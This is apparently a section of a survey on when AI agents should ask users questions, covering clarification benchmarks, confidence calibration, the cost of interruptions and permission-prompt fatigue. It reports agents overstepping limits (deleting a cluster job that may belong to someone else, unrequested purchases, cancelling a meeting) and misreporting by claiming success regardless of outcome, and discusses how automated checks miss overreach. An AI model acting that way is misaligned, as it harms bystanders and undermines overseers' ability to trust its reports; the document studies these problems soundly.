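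### Ask2Decide

None of these figures measures whether the agents asked about the right things. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test in which a program computes how much each missing fact matters. In each of its 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, the agent gets a request and incomplete records. An "operator" knows the missing facts but reveals them only when asked about something specific, so "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply.

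A plan has a loss of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is how far the plan falls short of the best one, as a fraction of the best plan's value. The importance of a missing fact is its regret:

Regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Regret is the loss an agent still risks if it chooses the safest plan without knowing a relevant fact. It is zero if the same plan is best whatever that fact turns out to be.

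In a task about blending sweets, the records list outdated prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Correcting either price lowers the achievable profit. The true glucose price leaves the best blend unchanged, so not knowing it causes zero regret when the agent knows everything else. The true maltose price changes the best blend, and not knowing it causes a regret of 0.093.

Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on journeys has no effect on its own but has a regret of 0.141 once the agent knows the other missing facts. Here too, a one-step calculation would miss the value of a question.

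The researchers paired facts that matter with "twins", which sound just as important but leave the best plan unchanged. In the rides task, the agent needs to know that the first vehicle must be back by 10:00, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline doesn't affect the plan. An agent that works out which facts could change its plan should ask about the first deadline more often than about the second.

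| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Loss, facts given | Loss, agent has to ask | Important facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

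The agents made the unworkable plans when they had to ask for facts. GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had every fact, so most of its loss came from what it failed to find out. On 17 larger tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

The comparison with twins is somewhat harsh on the agents because the test labels a fact by how much the actual answer matters, while value of information depends on all the answers an agent might get. Before asking, the agent doesn't know that the second vehicle is due at 10:40. If 9:00 was also plausible and would have changed the plan, the question was reasonable. Regret also doesn't account for how likely a fact is to be true. But these objections don't explain the unworkable plans, since the agents missed about half or more of the facts that did matter.

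After an operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 this way, although it had asked almost no questions. The researchers therefore score asking by the first plan only.

### LHAW and HiL-Bench

LHAW starts with tasks that agents can at least partly complete and deletes one or two pieces of information. Agents attempt each altered task several times. Pu and colleagues count the missing information as critical if the agents always fail, and as harmless if they reliably succeed. The final set has 285 tasks, and Gulati and colleagues drew the tasks for their study of timing from it. A simulated user answers questions about the deleted information and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement.

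On the software-tool tasks, being able to ask raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each. But GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions for the same improvement, gaining 0.07 points per question compared with 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its success rate stayed at 79%.

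LHAW's success rates do not penalise agents for bothering the user. Gain per question is a rough measure of efficiency, but it favours agents that ask only when the benefit is obvious and miss other worthwhile questions. Small gains are also unreliable. On code repair, Gemini 3 Flash's checkpoint score was 7 points higher when it could ask questions, even though it asked none.

HiL-Bench penalises both unnecessary questions and missed ones. Its 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries, each contain three to five gaps that the agent can't fill by itself. One task includes a request for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents usually discover these gaps only once they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% from the task description alone.

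The main score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that concerned a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asked 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and found four of five gaps would have 80% recall but 8% precision, giving an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

In the table, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

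| Task and model | Passed, all facts given | Passed, agent has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
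| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The pass rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only 14% of attempts. The researchers also chose tasks that agents almost never complete without asking, so the test doesn't show how often an agent asks when a task needs no question. Unlike Ask2Decide, Ask-F1 treats every gap as equally important.

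Trinh and colleagues then used the test to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The model earned 0.3 for a question about a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. With these values, LookOut's threshold formula implies that a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. The model also earned a reward for the share of gaps it found, which lowers the threshold to about 15% when there are four gaps.

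The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise when it needs help. But the same program judged the questions in both kinds of task, so the model may also have learned how to phrase questions that this program accepts.

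### What simulated users leave untested

HiL-Bench's simulated person answers a relevant question correctly and immediately, and replies "irrelevant question" to anything else. Real people may not know the answer, may misunderstand the question, or may take two days to reply.

Ask2Decide compared a simulated operator with 19 people, who played the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies omitted the fact needed to correct it, compared with only 7% of the ordinary simulator's replies. Tests with the ordinary simulator therefore overstate how well an operator's corrections can substitute for the agent's questions. The main results above come from a second simulator, which matched people more closely and omitted the fact 48% of the time.

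The choice of simulator didn't change the main finding. In a test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 tasks, 14 first plans were unworkable with the ordinary simulator and 16 with the adjusted one. When the operator supplied all the facts at the start, at most two were unworkable.

Even the human operators had an unusually easy job. They had the missing facts in front of them, the software checked each plan, and answering the agent was their only task, so its questions never interrupted other work. An agent could therefore do well on all three benchmarks and still ask at bad moments, or wait indefinitely for someone who has gone home.

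## When the agent's confidence is wrong

An agent whose goal probability is wrong can skip a question it should have asked. In the running example, where acting is worth p and asking is worth 0.7 + 0.2p, the assistant should ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.875. It chooses using its own estimate of p, but its results depend on how often users actually want the service.

### What a wrong probability costs

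| Agent's estimate | True frequency | What the agent does | Expected utility | Best option | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Acts | 0.60 | Ask, 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | Asks | 0.89 | Act, 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Asks | 0.86 | Ask, 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0.87 | Acts | 0.87 | Ask, 0.874 | 0.004 |

An error in the agent's confidence matters only if it moves the estimate across a threshold. An estimate of 0.3 is far off if the true probability is 0.8, but the agent should ask at either value. Near the threshold between asking and acting, an error of 0.01 can change the decision, but it does little harm because the two options have almost the same expected value there.

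Overconfidence is the more dangerous error in this example. An agent that acts when it shouldn't can lose up to 0.9, while one that asks when it should act loses at most 0.1, because a question is only a small bother to a user who wants the appointment.

The size of the loss also depends on the utilities. Suppose the action deletes a file, and an unwanted deletion has a utility of −10 instead of 0. The threshold for acting rises to about 0.99. An agent that estimates 0.995 when the truth is 0.9 acts, for an expected utility of −0.1, when asking would have given 0.88. Its estimate is off by less than 0.1, but the loss of 0.98 is more than four times the largest in the table.

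### How to measure calibration

A reliability diagram groups cases by the agent's confidence and plots how often it was right in each group. If the agent is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, and if it is overconfident they lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the group) × |observed frequency − average confidence|

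This average can hide errors that lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose an assistant correctly estimates 0.05 for 90 emails, but estimates 0.9 for ten others when the truth is 0.6. Its ECE is only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, yet it acts wrongly on all ten and loses 2.2 in total. Another assistant estimates 0.5 for every email when the truth is 0.35. Its ECE is 0.15, but it loses nothing because it should ask at both values. A designer therefore needs to check the diagram near the agent's thresholds, and needs enough cases there to do so.

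Even estimates with a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) can be uninformative. If users want an appointment after 35% of emails, an assistant that estimates 0.35 for every email has an ECE of zero but can't tell which emails those are. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

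### Recalibrating on held-out cases

Recalibration converts an agent's raw confidence into an observed frequency, using cases kept out of training. If users wanted the appointment in 60 of 100 held-out emails that the assistant rated 0.9, it can treat a rating of 0.9 as 0.6. The assistant then asks, which recovers the 0.22.

Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × s + b)))

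Here s is the raw score, and a and b are the values that best fit the held-out results. The method is named after John Platt, whom Horvitz also credits with the training technique behind LookOut's text classifier.

For a language model that chooses among fixed answers, temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, fitted this number on 1,000 factual questions and got 4.1 for GPT-4o. After scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.046. With only two possible answers, dividing the scores by 4.1 would turn a raw probability of 0.99 into 0.75.

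Isotonic regression maps stated confidence to corrected confidence with a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) applied it to the confidence that Qwen3-8B, a small model, stated on factual questions, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029.

None of these methods changes how the agent's cases rank by confidence. They can correct an agent that is too sure of everything, but they can't help it tell which of its guesses are wrong.

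### Confidence on single questions

A developer can estimate a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, by asking the model how sure it is, or by running it several times and checking how often the answers agree. Each method has drawbacks. Word probabilities change with typos and length, which is why *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* has the model rate its guesses about the user's meaning instead. Repeated runs multiply the cost and delay at every step of a long task.

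By 2023, researchers had reported that models are fairly well calibrated after initial training on text, and that the later training that turns them into assistants makes their calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The table gives the average ECE across the six models.

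| Measure of confidence | Before assistant training | After it, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is right | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage the model states | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same training, so the models became more capable as they became less calibrated. The training itself caused most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format caused a little.

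The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the first because the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked the model to rate it. Only a quarter of the options are right, so a model that rated every option at 90% would have an ECE of 0.65. The figure of 0.61 therefore mostly reflects how readily the models endorsed wrong answers that appeared to be their own.

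When the same answer appeared in the user's message, the models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points lower on average, and the expected calibration error fell by 0.18. Developers can use this without retraining by presenting an agent's plan as someone else's before asking the agent how likely the plan is to be right.

### Confidence over many steps

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after seeing the finished code.

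| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the code | AUROC, task alone | AUROC, after seeing the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and seeing the code didn't help them tell good work from bad. With 100 tasks, the small differences in AUROC could be due to chance. The study also doesn't show that the number of steps caused the overconfidence, because these tasks differ from multiple-choice questions in many other ways.

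Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that Claude went on to solve. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted people whether or not it needed help.

Agreement between the models was also misleading. Given only the task, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Repeated runs of one model can share a bias in the same way.

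Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Platt scaling lowered the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex much further, to 0.01, but left its AUROC at 0.58. After scaling, the agent's confidence scores would reflect that it fails about two tasks in three but would give little indication of which ones, so a person would have to check nearly all of its work or nearly none.

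Agents may be overconfident partly because of the feedback they get. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. It got an error message when its code was faulty, but not when it broke company policy.

An agent needs better evidence to tell its successes from its failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trains a small classifier to predict success from the model's internal activity at each action. Developers who can access a model only through a company's interface usually can't see this activity.

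These estimates are of the agent's chance of success, which is different from the goal probability. An agent may know exactly what the user wants but lack the skill to do it, and then no clarifying question will help. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents report two numbers at each step, their confidence in the next action and their doubt about whether the request was complete. In a simulated household where half the requests lacked a detail, agents that reported both were much better at asking about the incomplete requests than agents that reported only confidence. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in its actions in every test, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66.

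### When the true goal is missing from the list

Recalibration assumes that the agent is considering the right possibilities. Suppose the user who gets the lunch email wants an appointment with probability 0.54, wants nothing with probability 0.06, and wants to decline the invitation with probability 0.40. An assistant that never considers declining divides all the probability between the other two goals, which puts the appointment at 0.54/0.60 = 0.9, so it acts. If a user who wants to decline values an unwanted appointment at 0, acting is worth 0.54, while asking whether the user wants an appointment is worth about 0.81.

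More evidence doesn't correct this, because a goal that starts at a probability of zero stays at zero. REVOIR has a version of this problem because the users it simulates all mean one of its five guesses, so it can undervalue a question that would reveal a sixth. The model can add new guesses after each message from the real user, which partly remedies this.

Recalibration helps a little if the held-out emails include just as many users who wanted to decline. It would lower the assistant's confidence from 0.9 to 0.54, so the assistant would ask. But a "no" to a question about an appointment wouldn't reveal that the user wanted to decline. An open question or a choice such as KnowNo's "an option not listed here" could. Matsnev's measure of doubt also helps, because an agent can notice that a request is incomplete without listing everything it might mean.

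### When conditions change

A recalibrated probability is reliable only to the extent that the held-out cases resemble the present ones. Suppose an assistant's 0.9 was accurate until its user moved to an office where colleagues often mention lunch out of politeness. If the true frequency there is 0.6, the assistant loses 0.22 each time, just as it would have without recalibration.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that models judge their own answers less reliably when conditions differ from training. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones. The Friday agent that cancelled the meeting with the division director made a related mistake when it over-generalised from its training examples.

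The fix is to keep checking results and recalibrate on recent cases. This can work quickly if the change is large. If an assistant is right 90% of the time when it reports 0.9 confidence, it would make four or more mistakes in ten such cases only about 1% of the time, so four rejected appointments out of ten strongly suggest that its confidence is too high. But someone has to notice the mistakes, because an agent that reports success whatever happens can't supply the data for its own recalibration. Until new data arrive, it is safer for the agent to ask more often.

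### Whether better calibration improves asking

No published study appears to have changed only an agent's calibration, while holding its ranking of cases and its utilities fixed, and measured both how often it asked a user and how well it did its tasks. A few experiments come close.

Ding and colleagues trained an agent to read data files whose format it had to guess from the file name. It could test its guess first, but each test reduced its reward. The agent earned an average of 0.269 with estimates from a trained predictor and 0.251 with equal probabilities for every format. When the researchers swapped the probabilities of the right and wrong formats and raised the wrong format's probability to 95%, it earned 0.203. Confidently wrong estimates therefore lowered the reward almost four times as much as uninformative ones did. The swap made the estimates less accurate as well as less calibrated,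 and the agent was testing files rather than asking a person.

Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to make it more or less confident while it answered multiple-choice questions that it could decline. It declined 66.5% of them at the lowest confidence and 7.0% at the highest, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54%. By these figures, only about half of the additional answers were right, so the extra confidence was worthwhile only if declining was worth less than half as much as a correct answer. The experiment shows that confidence can drive the decision to decline, but declining a question, unlike asking a user, doesn't bring a reply.

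An agent's decision to ask may depend only loosely on its confidence. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested models on working out which item a description refers to. The models were only slightly less confident on the items where they asked for clarification. Only 42% of Qwen-72B's questions were relevant to the task, and people's answers didn't improve its accuracy. More accurate confidence estimates would do little to help an agent that doesn't use them to decide when to ask.

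Matsnev's agents were instructed to ask whenever their doubt about the request reached a threshold, so they had to use their estimates of that doubt. Changing the threshold should have the same effect on their choices as recalibrating the estimates and leaving the threshold alone, as long as the ranking of cases stays the same. The table shows the results from the simulated household.

| Model | Incomplete requests it asked about, at thresholds of 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 | Tasks completed, at the same thresholds |
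|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62% / 48% / 4% | 44% / 46% / 31% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64% / 61% / 30% | 56% / 69% / 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% / 93% / 98% | 14% / 23% / 35% |

At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions and completed fewer tasks. DeepSeek did best at that threshold, because it still asked about nearly every incomplete request but asked fewer needless questions. The same stated doubt evidently means different things in different models, so a threshold that works for one can fail for another. These results come from about 100 tasks per setting, and Matsnev ran the agents afresh each time. DeepSeek asked about more incomplete requests at 0.75 than at 0.5, which raising the threshold alone could not cause, so some of the differences are due to chance or to the changed instructions.

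## When the cost to the user is misjudged

An agent that estimates the user's goal perfectly can still ask at the wrong times if it misjudges how much a question burdens the user. In the running example, acting is worth p, doing nothing is worth 0.9 − 0.6p, and asking is worth 0.7 + 0.2p.

### What a wrong cost does

Suppose a question costs 0.3 more than the agent believes, perhaps because the user is in the middle of a presentation. Asking is then worth 0.4 + 0.2p. At a goal probability of 0.3, the agent asks and gets 0.46, although doing nothing would have given 0.72. It should never ask this user anything, because a question could gain at most 0.25 before the extra 0.3 is subtracted.

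Now suppose the agent overestimates the cost of asking by 0.3. At a goal probability of 0.6, it values asking at 0.52 and acting at 0.60, so it acts, although asking would have given 0.82. Four in ten of these users get an appointment they didn't want, without being asked.

| Goal probability | Loss if the agent underestimates the cost by 0.3 | Loss if it overestimates the cost by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
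| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Asking unnecessarily does the most harm when the agent is already fairly sure, because the answer adds little, while failing to ask does the most harm when the agent is torn between options. If the cost estimate is off by 0.3, neither loss can exceed 0.3, because the error can't make an option look best when another is better by more than that. The loss from an error in the goal probability has no such limit, since it grows with the stakes. But an agent that misjudges the cost may repeat the mistake dozens of times a day.

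### Why the cost is hard to learn

The cost of being asked differs between people, and for one person it can change within seconds. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, treat it as unknown. They write λ for the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of demand on their attention, and calculate the λ at which two ways of asking are equally good. If one way earns 6 more points of reward than the other but uses 2 more units of attention, the two are equally good at λ = 3, and the first suits users with a lower λ. A designer can use this calculation to see which users a policy suits, but not to find the current user's λ.

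The agent has to infer how much a question bothers the user from their behaviour, which is ambiguous. A user who ignores a question may be content for the agent to proceed, may be away from the desk, or may be annoyed. Suppose these have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 before the agent asks, and that a contented user ignores 30% of questions, an absent one all of them and an annoyed one 60%. If the user doesn't answer, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24. The agent should proceed in the first case, wait in the second and ask less in the third, but none of the three has a probability as high as 0.5.

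A user who approves most of an agent's proposals may not want fewer check-ins. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that takes an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that the developer wants fewer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn against reading repeated approval as a preference, because participants also clicked "allow" out of habit or because a deadline was close.

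An agent that overestimates the cost of asking may never discover its error. In the example, an agent that includes the extra 0.3 in its estimate doesn't ask at any goal probability, so it never sees a user answer cheerfully. An agent that underestimates the cost keeps asking and can notice when users are irritated. Occasionally asking at random would give the first agent the evidence it lacks, though some of those questions would be unwelcome.

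### Costs that single-question models leave out

Dong and colleagues subtract the same constant for every question. Suppose instead that the first question of the day costs the user 0.05, each later question costs 0.05 more than the one before, and every answer is worth 0.22. The user benefits from each of the first four questions, for a total gain of 0.38. If ten questions come up, an agent that assumes each one costs 0.05 asks them all and leaves the user 0.55 worse off than if it had asked none.

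Several agents make this worse if each counts only its own questions. Five agents that each stop at four questions still send the user twenty. In 2007, Horvitz suggested that when a few people oversee many semi-autonomous systems, the systems should coordinate the timing and nature of their requests. Wang and colleagues' queueing policy does part of this by accounting for how much each question delays the others, but it assumes that the person's twentieth answer is as good as the first.

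People who face frequent permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. This approval fatigue raises the cost of asking and lowers the value of the answer. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and would cause a loss of 10. If the user blocks 17% of dangerous commands, each prompt prevents an average loss of 0.017. If the user blocks 5%, each prompt prevents 0.005. A prompt that costs the user 0.01 is worth showing in the first case but not in the second.

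### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because users who read each prompt carefully would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

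At Anthropic's request, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can explain only part of this, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may also have cared less than usual because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

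Uninformative prompts may be part of the problem. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with one designed to show the consequences. With a chronological log of the same facts, the figure was 33%, though the difference between the log and the consequence prompt could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the consequence prompt.

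People say they read more carefully than these results suggest. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so their attention may be selective. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may read plans more closely, or the plans may be wrong more often.

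Tired users can also turn the questions off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analyses, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. A needless prompt can therefore do far more harm than wasting a few seconds if it leads a user to turn off all the others.

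### Costs to other people, and what designers count

The person who answers a question doesn't always bear the consequences. In an incident Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

Suppose that reading a request properly costs the user 0.05 and has a 1% chance of preventing a loss of 10, of which 9 would fall on a colleague. The expected benefit of reading is 0.10 for the two of them together but only 0.01 for the user, who therefore has reason to skim. An agent that learns the cost of asking from this user's impatience will not count the colleague's loss. The Electric Elves had the opposite problem, because colleagues waited while the user thought.

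Designers can also consider the drawbacks of asking but not the benefits. A company that measures finished tasks has a reason to remove questions, and Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because keener users may have adopted it first, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone wanted the extra changes.

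Anthropic also looked at harm. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The flagged sessions weren't a random sample, and a model graded them.

A designer who mainly wants to avoid blame has the opposite incentive. An extra prompt does the designer almost no harm, and after an accident the designer can point to a record of the user clicking "allow".

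### Letting users set the rules

If users know their own costs, the obvious remedy is to let them decide in advance when the agent should ask. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second decided only the cases that an automated reviewer referred to them, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

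| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They then approved more of the unrequested actions than the other groups did, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Their total time, including setting the rules, wasn't reliably shorter than that of people who approved everything.

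The group with the most prompts approved the fewest unrequested actions, which doesn't fit easily with a simple account of fatigue. Eighteen prompts in a short session may be too few to tire anyone. The comparison of approval rates is also uneven, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action didn't see requests for it. Yan expects rules to save more time over longer use, which is plausible because people set them only once.

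### Learning the cost from behaviour

After every decision the developer makes, Hedwig adjusts how often it checks in. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change and the number of earlier approvals and denials, and interrupts only if the score is low enough. It also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could help distinguish trust from fatigue.

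Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious and a permissive developer, then tested it on 11 file-writing operations. For the cautious developer, Hedwig checked in six times, including on all four operations that a language-model judge considered worth checking. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, checked in on two of the four. For the permissive developer, the judge considered no operations worth checking, but Hedwig still checked in four times, partly by design. No real developer took part, so the test can't show whether Hedwig would mistake a tired user for a trusting one.

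### Asking once for several steps

Batching replaces many small requests with a few larger ones. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets each right 95% of the time. Each check takes the user 10 seconds. If a check reveals an error, finding and redoing the faulty work takes 10 seconds for every step since the last check.

| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 105 seconds |
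| After every second step | 60 seconds |
| Halfway and at the end | 43 seconds |
| Only at the end | 50 seconds |

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compute the best times for users to check an agent's work with a fuller version of this calculation, which works backwards from the end of the task. In a study of 48 people supervising simulated agents with built-in mistakes, the planned checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

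The comparison supports adding a few checks to an agent that otherwise has none. It doesn't show that people review a batch of steps as carefully as they would review each step on its own. The method also minimises only time, so it needs a separate rule for steps such as sending a payment, where a check five steps later is too late.

### Limiting the number of questions

An agent with a fixed budget of questions doesn't need to know the cost of asking. A budget of three in effect assigns zero cost to the first three questions and infinite cost to the fourth. This is crude, but it limits the damage when an agent badly underestimates the cost.

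Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of one to three questions on customer-service tasks with eight language models and simulated users. They scored the effort each question demanded of the user as 1 point, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable, as judged by another model. A clear question that only the user can answer might score 1.2, while a muddled one whose answer is in the order history might score 2.5. Human annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, and when they saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the scores 75% of the time about which conversation took more.

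| Method | Task reward | Attention cost (0–100) | Value of questions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Told to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
| Estimated value of each question | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Budget of one to three | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Budget, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

The budget halved the attention cost and reduced the reward by about a tenth. The review in the last row compares each proposed question with a record of what the user has already said, and blocks the question if the record contains the answer. The third row shows the result for an adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method that scores questions by information gain, so its poor result isn't direct evidence against the original method.

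Asking more questions doesn't always improve even the agent's success at the task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), success on airline and retail tasks peaked at a moderate question budget and then levelled off or fell, possibly because the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

A limit on the number of questions doesn't account for the stakes of each one, so an agent that has used its three questions on seat preferences can't ask which of two bookings to cancel. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that the service requires from the limit, which is sensible for permission requests but doesn't address approval fatigue.

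### Making mistakes easy to undo

The last remedy makes many questions unnecessary. In the earlier case, where a user can dismiss an unwanted appointment and still end up with 0.7, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3p, which is at least as good as asking at every goal probability p. The agent should act when p is above about 0.22 and do nothing when it is below. Underestimating the cost of a question can then make the agent pester users only if its estimate is lower than the cost in the example.

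Claude Code's auto mode applies this reasoning to edits inside a project. It makes them without a prompt or an automated check because version control lets the user review them later. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier unless an existing rule allows them. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

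Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings reserved for actions that can't be. However, undoing an action does little for other people once the agent has published a confidential file or deleted a colleague's running job.
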